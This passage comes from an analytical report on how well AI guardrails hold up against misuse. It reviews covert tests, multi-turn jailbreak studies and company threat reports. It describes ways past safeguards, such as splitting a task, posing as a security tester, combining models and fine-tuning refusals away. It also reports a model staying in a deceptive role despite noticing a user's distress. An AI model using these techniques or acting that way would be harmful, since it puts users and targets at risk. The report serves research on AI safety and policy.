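One of the companies' four main objections came from Anthropic, which pointed out that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, so the test couldn't show how much the chatbots helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit. Anthropic is right that the test couldn't measure how much the chatbots helped, but a guardrail can fail even when the information is available elsewhere. Under OpenAI's own policy, its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent,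 even if the same information would be appropriate in another context.

Anthropic also argued that GAO had run too few trials. GAO accepted this and agreed that its test captured one moment, had no statistical significance and couldn't be used to rank the companies. GAO tested each chatbot only once. Even if we treat the four tests as a single experiment, investigators with a 47 percent chance of success each time would still succeed all four times in one experiment in twenty. So we can't use the result to estimate how often an attacker would succeed, but even one success shows that the guardrails could fail.

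OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. GAO pointed to its description of the method and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement without the transcripts. The companies face a similar difficulty. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asks GAO for more detail so that it can reproduce the results and strengthen its guardrails. GAO had good reasons to keep the prompts out of a public report, but withholding them makes the findings harder to check.

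The fourth objection was that the models were old. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and all four companies say they have improved their products since. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), said that the GPT-6 models considerably improved safety. OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and it generally refused more of them or gave safer alternatives.

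Nobody outside OpenAI has verified the replay, and its design favours the newer model. GAO's investigators could choose each message based on the previous answer. A replay only sends the old messages to a new model, while a real attacker who was refused would try something else.

One company suspended a GAO investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was for safety or by mistake. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid US accounts GAO used pose less risk than free or foreign ones, but a subscription fee is unlikely to deter someone planning a bombing.

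### Persistence

The GAO investigators kept trying after a model refused, which many standard tests don't do. The technology company Cisco measured the difference this makes on 15 hosted models, using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that continued over several messages. Help Net Security reports in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) that GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from a few percent on single prompts to nearly 25 percent in longer conversations. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from about 18 to 73 percent. The Claude models' rates rose less, from a few percent to between 11 and 16 percent.

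The ranking of models also changed when attackers persisted over a conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed relatively often on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, at about 8 percent.

The models' settings also affected the results. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst result, 88 percent, but switching on its reasoning mode cut that roughly in half. Timm and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels because extra reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. Customers who choose a cheaper or faster setting may therefore have weaker guardrails than FAR.AI measured.

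In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences that had held automated, single-message attacks to success rates below 10 percent. Human attackers who used several messages succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. A defence that stops the attacks its designers tried may still fail once attackers adapt.

Newer figures for chemical and biological misuse come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It gives the chance that a model's guardrails break within one attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra this is 1.4 percent in chemistry and 2.9 percent in biology, and for Gemini 4 Neon it is 5.7 and 6.2 percent. (Gray Swan (2026) also does private evaluations for AI labs, but states that it pays for the public ones itself and controls what they report.)

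These rates are low, but, as iAfrica reports, the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A simple calculation shows how much persistence could matter. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At a success rate of 2.9 percent per attempt, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 6.2 percent, the chance would be 96 percent.

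Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the formula can be misleading. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8 percent of the messages broke a guardrail. If attempts were independent, anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94 percent chance of success. But only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke a guardrail. Some of the others probably gave up early. The successful ones averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that a minority of skilled people found approaches they could reuse. The average success rate per attempt is therefore probably too high for a typical person and too low for an expert.

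### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

All these percentages depend on what the testers count as a success. Counting refusals is the simplest method, but an answer can open with an apology and then give the forbidden instructions, or open with "Sure" and contain only safety advice. Timm and colleagues told the people labelling answers to ignore such openings and judge the substance.

Refusal counts can also hide a serious failure in a long conversation. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an agency video interview that the investigators got the information they were after. Yet one company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less harmful than the request. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies, which would be an excellent score on most benchmarks.

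Tests of guardrails can also exaggerate the danger if they ignore whether a model's answers are accurate. Scale AI's DualChem benchmark has 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company reports that models answered most of the questions even when they recognised the possible harm, but that the answers were generally only about 50 percent accurate. The best models reached about 67 percent. Someone who followed these answers through a long procedure would probably go wrong somewhere.

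Timm and colleagues didn't check the answers' accuracy either. Disguising a request can make a model's answers worse, so an attack could count as a success even if it produced nonsense. But they cite recent research that found this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. AISI's experts also got answers of nearly full quality, so developers shouldn't rely on jailbroken models giving bad advice.

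Automated grading is another source of error. FAR.AI used a language model to score the answers and compared its scores with human labels on 600 examples. The model wrongly marked 2.3 percent of the failed attacks as successful, but it missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones, and 33 percent of those in biology.

The grader's misses matter a lot because an attack has to pass a 75 percent threshold to count as universal. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67 percent and fail. In the cyber domain, where the grader missed 11.4 percent, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 89 percent and pass. FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Since ten passed despite the grader's errors, the misses can't be spread quite evenly. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks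 in biology is weaker evidence of strong guardrails than finding none in cyber. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors are similar enough across models that the ranking still holds, which is plausible given how far apart the models are.

### Why the results differ

AISI's experts could spend hours studying one system and designing an attack for it, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. A model could well withstand all 1,500 of those attacks and still fail against a patient specialist. Timm and colleagues describe even the strongest guardrails as "still imperfect". AISI's report covers systems released up to October 2025, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out. Those two may take an expert much longer than seven hours to break, but FAR.AI's result doesn't show that they are unbreakable.

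GAO's investigators needed only one workable plan from each chatbot, and they could rephrase a question as often as they liked. A jailbreak that worked on a third of requests would have been useful to them, but FAR.AI required success on 54 out of 72. This difference, along with GAO's use of older models, explains how Claude and ChatGPT could fail GAO's test in the spring while their successors passed FAR.AI's in the summer.

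The choice of subject matters as much as the method. Developers have concentrated their protections on a few domains, above all biological weapons, partly because some kinds of monitoring cover only one category of request. AISI adds that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without blocking honest users. FAR.AI chose weapons and cyberattacks because developers have worked hardest on them, and expects that a company with weak guardrails there probably has weak ones elsewhere. But strong guardrails in one domain don't imply strong ones in others. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology but many in the other four domains, and a company could do well in all five and still neglect everything else.

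Ordinary violence is one subject on which guardrails have been weak. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, and CNN published a test in which researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with attacks such as school shootings. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, with advice on targets and weapons, according to GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

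## How are AI models being misused in practice?

The people who test guardrails mean no harm, so outsiders learn about malicious users mostly from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have closed and what the account holders were doing. These reports include many cases of successful misuse. Guardrails often blocked openly harmful requests but allowed the same project when the user split it into ordinary-looking tasks.

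Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

The fullest source on individual cases is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they show what people have managed to do with Claude but provide little evidence of what is common.

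Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models, which have the strictest safeguards. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so the public had access to it for less than a third of the period.

### Hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign it labelled GTG-1002. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 companies and government agencies and had broken into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation. The hackers got Claude to help by splitting the operation into small technical jobs and posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, too late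 to prevent every break-in. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed the hackers down.

Several security researchers doubted this account. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as server addresses) that other organisations need to search their own networks for the same intruder. Dan Tentler questioned whether attackers could get so much unsupervised work out of a model that other users found unreliable. The criticism was fair, because nobody outside the company could check the 80 to 90 percent figure. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model added to the attackers' abilities, since ordinary hacking software already automates many steps of an attack.

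Anthropic's 2026 cases give outsiders more to check. The most serious is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic tentatively links to Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. The hackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority in North Africa, well before the ban. Anthropic published indicators this time, and Microsoft had already described the same method of infecting hotel guests' devices in July 2026. That supports the account of the break-ins, although only Anthropic can see how much of the work Claude did.

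Criminals used the model in a similar way. Anthropic suspects that several of the accounts it banned belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. After breaking into a software company, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

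One of the affiliates also stole a victim's API key, the credential that lets a company's software call the model, and used it to run further attacks for about three weeks. The victim is billed for this use and also falls under suspicion, because the traffic seems to come from an honest customer. Account monitoring is much less effective against an attacker using someone else's account.

Anthropic concludes that people no longer need much skill to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who broke into the websites and suppliers of European political organisations and took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions. The other cases are weaker evidence. For example, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing,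 and one had interned at a security company.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware to use against people in Iran, which is the clearest figure for what the guardrails blocked. It did worse when the user split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions, and the user ended up with a working program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Anthropic saw the user build and test these tools but not attack anyone with them, so it may have closed the accounts before any harm. It can't be sure, because the user could have carried out attacks without Claude.

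In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported the same weakness in the company's own model. Gemini had refused to help a hacker linked to China until the hacker claimed to be taking part in a security competition.

### Weapons and surveillance

Anthropic added conventional weapons to its threat reports only in 2026. The most alarming case it describes involves a cell in northern Yemen that worked on a guided rocket and on missiles, one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The members used Claude in place of software engineers, with one copy writing guidance software, another doing research and a third checking the first one's code.

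Claude's guardrails blocked many of the cell's requests, but others got through because the cell hid the software's purpose and split the work between sessions. The cell test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever had a usable weapon, but by the time it banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

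A ban also came too late in Mali. A consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, one component no longer required a warrant before compiling a file on whoever used a given number. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not affect the finished system, which runs on the operator's own computers with a local model.

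Some misuse is nearly impossible to recognise from a single request. A price enquiry or customs form, for example, looks the same whether or not the buyer is evading sanctions. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods despite trade controls. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described this purpose, which a more careful person would have avoided.

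### Biology

The five biology cases in the same report are harder to judge because the users were working scientists and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic was concerned that state-linked laboratories in countries where it doesn't offer Claude were using the model through disguised connections for research that could make pathogens or toxins more dangerous.

Anthropic's classifiers seem to have worked in the cases they were designed for. In one case, they blocked every request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. In another, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. Anthropic judges that this help was limited and mostly clerical.

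The chikungunya researchers had been using a platform that resold access to several companies' models. After the block, the platform's developer had the software send sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

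The classifiers blocked little of the work in the other three cases. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins that might become medicines. The classifiers let this work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass harm. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't tell good intentions from bad in such technical work, and that the company should offer the most advanced biological help only to users it has vetted. Anthropic sells vetted access, so it benefits commercially from this conclusion, but the cases support it.

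### Influence operations

OpenAI's latest such report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. OpenAI gave this campaign the second-highest rating on an impact scale, the first time it had rated any operation so high, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

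AI-generated propaganda contributed little to the rating. The operators posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. Polish media reported on one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told the station that this shortcut helped get them caught.

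A progress report contains little that would trigger a guardrail. These reports were also unreliable, because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with and even asked the model to help find events they could claim. OpenAI therefore had to check the claims against what had appeared in public, and it couldn't confirm all of them.

The Iranian campaign used AI more directly, to write and pitch articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and placed nearly 100 of them with about a dozen outlets. CNA reports that the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had been publishing for over a year when OpenAI announced the ban. Many operations achieve much less. In June 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese-linked campaign against American data centres and found no evidence that it had meaningful reach beyond its own activity.

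### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud affects far more people than the cases above. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese studio was running more than 20 dating apps on which most of the people were not real. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 characters and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, an average of up to 94 each. The apps charged users to keep talking. The studio also paid real people to appear in the same feed, roughly one for every three AI characters, to take video calls and ease suspicion.

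The guardrails blocked almost nothing. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the charges or the claim that everyone on the app was human. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway. This was a plain failure of the model's training.

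In Cambodia, a criminal network used ChatGPT to translate messages, invent investment experts and forge passports and legal notices. OpenAI started investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. Some of the people typing the messages may have been victims too. The accounts contained records of workers' debts and fines, along with references to detention and escape attempts.

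Official statistics show roughly how much fraud there is, but not how much of it involves AI. Americans reported losing \$12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, including \$2.95 billion to impostors, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Scammers impersonated banks and relatives long before chatbots existed. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the message, so a count of complaints that mention AI would miss many cases and include some in which the victim wrongly blamed AI.

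### Sexual images and the Grok episode

Grok's users mostly just had to ask, whereas users in the earlier cases had to deceive the model or the company. xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built Grok into the social network X. In late December 2025, people on X began telling Grok to undress women in photographs that others had posted, and Grok posted the altered pictures as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that time. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance could move it by a fifth either way. The researchers didn't examine users' prompts, so the 3 million includes an unknown number of images of invented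 people or of people who had consented. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, Grok would have produced 300,000 such images.

This failure differed from a jailbreak because xAI had chosen to allow much of the behaviour. It had already promoted a "spicy" mode for sexual content in its image generator, and it set weak limits on what users could do to photographs of real people. In January 2026, X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers. The following week, after regulators and governments protested, it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Since the company could announce this block within three weeks, it could probably have had one from the start. Tests that measure how hard guardrails are to defeat would miss this problem.

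Other offenders use tools that no company supervises. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It placed 65 percent of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under UK law. Part of the rise must reflect the rapid improvement of video models in general, and the charity can count only what its analysts find. Offenders can make such videos with open-weight models on their own computers, where no developer sees their requests, although the police or the charity may find the videos later.

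### How much the record can prove

The threat reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens and that guardrails sometimes fail to stop it. Companies have little reason to invent cases that embarrass them, although they do have an interest in presenting their models as powerful and their investigators as effective. The reports are poor evidence of how much misuse there is. If a company catches a share $d$ of the accounts that people misuse, and bans $B$ of them, the true number is

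$$M = \frac{B}{d}$$

If Anthropic caught half of all misused accounts, the 832 it banned imply a total of about 1,700, but if it caught one in a hundred, the total would be 83,200. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of misused accounts that companies catch, though the few clues suggest that it is well below 100%. WhatsApp had to alert OpenAI to the Cambodian network, and in GAO's covert test only one of the four companies suspended an investigator's account, after the testing had ended. If the number of bans doubles next year, that could mean twice as much misuse or twice as many people looking for it.

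The cases that companies catch also differ from those they miss, because more careful people are less likely to appear in the record. The Russian operators described their own work to ChatGPT, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed a server's address and several login credentials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that misusers may also divide their work among several AI models. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report ran a private model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. Anthropic could read the researcher's conversations with Claude, but developers receive no logs from models that people run on their own machines.

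For mass-casualty weapons, the record is mostly an absence. There is no publicly known case in which an AI model's help with a biological or chemical weapon led to mass deaths. People cite this as proof that guardrails work, and others cite it as proof that the danger was exaggerated. A small calculation shows why it proves neither. Suppose that 20 groups a year seriously try to build such a weapon with AI, that guardrails stop 90 percent of them, and that nine in ten of the rest fail in the laboratory. On average that gives 0.2 attacks a year. Now suppose that the guardrails are useless but only two groups a year try, and nine in ten fail in the laboratory. That also gives 0.2 attacks a year. If attacks occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

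$$P_0 = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, so in both of these invented worlds the chance of having seen no attack by now is about 45 percent. Even at 0.75 attacks a year, or one every 16 months, the chance of seeing none would be 5 percent, so four years without an attack can't rule out a high rate with much confidence. The early years are also weaker evidence, because the chatbots of 2023 could give attackers much less help.

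Counts of attempted misuse would show which of the two possibilities is true, and only the companies can collect them. Anthropic made a start by searching 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 separate biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Similar searches by other companies, repeated every few months with the same method, would show whether the number of worrying projects is growing, at least among people who use hosted models.

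## Which misuse can guardrails in a model not stop?

Better training and classifiers could stop many of the jailbreaks and disguised requests described so far, but some misuse would continue even if no jailbreak worked. People can ask for something harmless and use it to do harm, or divide a project between several models. They can also switch to a model with weaker guardrails, or download a model and remove its guardrails.

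### Harmless requests with harmful purposes

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the safety of an AI system usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their main example is a phishing email that tells an employee a project is due today and asks her to open the attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the criminal never shows to the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any business emails.

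Guardrails also can't stop disinformation when a propagandist asks a model for accurate summaries of true news stories and adds the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

Guardrails in a model can't stop misuse that relies on requests legitimate users also make. A phisher who asks for an ordinary email doesn't have to defeat any guardrail. Neither does a criminal who asks a model to find the flaws in a piece of software, since whoever repairs the software has to find them too. This problem is different from jailbreaks, which developers might eventually fix.

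Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to biological weapons. Most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask, such as how to keep cells alive in a laboratory, is ordinary biology, and a model that refused all of it would be useless to biologists. The argument is right about cell culture but much less convincing about how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Few people need that answer, those who do can apply for vetted access, and giving it to the wrong person could be catastrophic. A developer can therefore block the question for everyone else without knowing why anyone is asking.

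Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes an exception for sexual images of children, which they say models should refuse to produce whatever the purpose. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff, unlike blocking all emails.

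With this correction, the argument is really about the cost of refusing honest people. Let $q$ be the share of requests of some kind that come from people who mean harm, $D$ the average damage from answering one of those, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest request. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

$$qD > (1-q)C$$

If one request in 10,000 is malicious, the invented damage figures used earlier (\$50 for a fraud attempt and \$2.5 billion for an attempt to start a pandemic) give an expected damage per request of half a cent for fraud and \$250,000 for a pandemic. Refusing to write emails isn't worthwhile if it costs an honest user even one cent, but refusing to explain how to enhance a pathogen almost certainly is. Requests for software exploits fall in between, which is why developers have trouble with them.

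A developer can also learn about intent by looking at an account's history. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests together and sometimes has a real attack to compare them with. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a phisher, and an analyst knows of several clues that are each three times as common in phishers' accounts as in honest ones. One clue raises the chance that the account belongs to a phisher to only about 1 in 3,300. If the clues are independent, eight of them raise it to about 40 percent, since

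$$\text{odds after} = \frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 3^8 \approx 0.66$$

That justifies human review, but not an automatic ban. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had reliable evidence of how well such monitoring worked, and that is still true.

### Dividing a task between models

The Iranian spyware builder and the Yemeni rocket cell got help from Claude by splitting their work between sessions. An attacker can also split work between models from different companies. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested how much this helps in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They observed that many harmful projects combine a difficult, innocent part with an easy, harmful one. A leading model can do the difficult part and won't refuse, because that part is innocent. A weaker model with looser guardrails can then do the rest.

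In their first experiment, the goal was a working program that contained a deliberate security flaw, such as someone might slip into a shared software project. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, which made 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, never produced such a program on its own because it refused. The weaker models mostly complied but often lacked the skill:

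| Weaker model | Success alone | Success combined with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Claude's guardrails never failed in this experiment, because the researchers asked it only for secure code. Combinations of models also did better than single models at producing explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets.

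Jones and colleagues emphasise the largest jump, from 2 to 43 percent. Mixtral gained only 6 percentage points, since it could already do a quarter of the tasks alone. The team relied on GPT-4 to judge whether the programs worked and contained the flaw, because paying security experts to check 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. All these models are long out of date, so the percentages don't apply to current ones. But success generally rose when either model in the pair was more capable, so Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow.

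Combining models works when the harmful part is easy, such as editing a finished program. But if the harmful part is also the hardest, as with enhancing a pathogen, the attacker needs the leading model for the step it refuses. Jones and colleagues also point out that someone who can do the harmful part without help, such as a skilled programmer who could insert the flaw by hand, gains nothing from a second model. So combining models matters most for people with little skill and for anyone who wants to automate the work on a large scale.

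The platform in the chikungunya case already did something similar when it sent sensitive questions to a more permissive model. Testing one model at a time would miss this kind of misuse. Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination and continuing after release, because each new model creates new combinations.

### Switching to the weakest model

An attacker may not need the best-guarded model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 but hundreds for Grok 4.5. Almost any model can write a persuasive scam email, so one company's refusal delays a scammer by only a few minutes.

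For harder tasks, changing models also means using a less capable one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, but it was well behind the best American models, which were tested with their outer safeguards switched off (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, the most capable models wrote exploits that achieved full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

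The difference was smaller in a simulated attack on a company's network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best models got through 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3 got through 17. The two strongest models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 completed it in one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what guardrails on the leading models are worth. If $g_m$ is the chance of getting past the guardrails of model $m$, and $s_m$ is the chance that the attack then succeeds, a sensible attacker chooses the model with the highest product:

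$$P = \max_m \; g_m s_m$$

Suppose the guardrails on the best closed models stop 99 percent of attackers and Kimi K3's stop none. An attacker would then succeed 0.65 percent of the time with a closed model, down from 65 percent without guardrails, but 10 percent of the time with Kimi K3. Because the attacker can switch to Kimi K3, the closed models' guardrails reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of 6.5, although a test of those guardrails alone would suggest a factor of 100. Improving them further would not lower this attacker's chances.

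Even the factor of 6.5 may be too high, because weaker models are often cheaper. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one attempt at the same network exercise at about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who succeeds one time in ten and can afford ten independent attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the exercise had no defenders, and on a real network each failed attempt might alert them. Repeated attempts also don't help if the model can't do one of the steps.

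Real attackers do both. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Other hackers kept working with Claude despite refusals and bans, which suggests that they found its extra ability worth the trouble. The weakest-model argument is therefore strong for fraud and simple hacking, but much weaker for attacks that require the best models.

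### Removing the guardrails from an open-weight model

The model with the weakest guardrails will often be an open-weight one. Hosted classifiers and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a private copy. Refusal training is part of the weights and comes with the download, but anyone who has the weights can reverse it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples that answer requests the original model would have refused.

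Refusal training is easy to reverse because it leaves the underlying knowledge largely intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as learning a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model already has. Researchers have tried to design protections that survive tampering, but at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone them.

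Companies can also weaken a model's guardrails by accident. In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports. A company that adapts a model to write insurance letters may never notice that its protections have weakened. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused but complied after a few more attempts.

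### How much time a closed model's guardrails buy

Closed models are still more capable than open ones, so their guardrails delay access to the most dangerous abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. It measured this with an index that combines many tests, and the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months.

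The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks and the upper end from AISI's simulated networks, which it considers weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. The general lag may have grown slightly while the cyber lag shrank, but the measurements differ too much to establish a trend. The newsletter Interconnects notes that such comparisons run every model with the same simple tools, although developers train models to work with more elaborate software. The lag in practice could therefore be longer or shorter.

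Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open model matches it in June. Perfect guardrails on the closed model would block about five months of misuse, plus whatever harm defenders prevent by using those months to prepare. Five months is long enough to fix a known software flaw but far too short to replace the old equipment in a country's hospitals.

The average lag may not hold for sudden advances. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had recorded. UK AISI warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict when open models will match them. Kimi K3 clearly hadn't done so by July. But in October Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly \$1,000 per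 release.

The delay is longer for some attackers because the largest open models are expensive to run. They need far more computing power than a home computer has, and a supplier who rents it out might notice the misuse. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI systems within a year. A lone offender who wants complete privacy may therefore wait several months longer than a well-funded group.

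The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies, most of them Chinese. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Since then, according to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba has announced its latest Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent has reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model. If other developers do the same, closed models' guardrails will delay misuse for longer.

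### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

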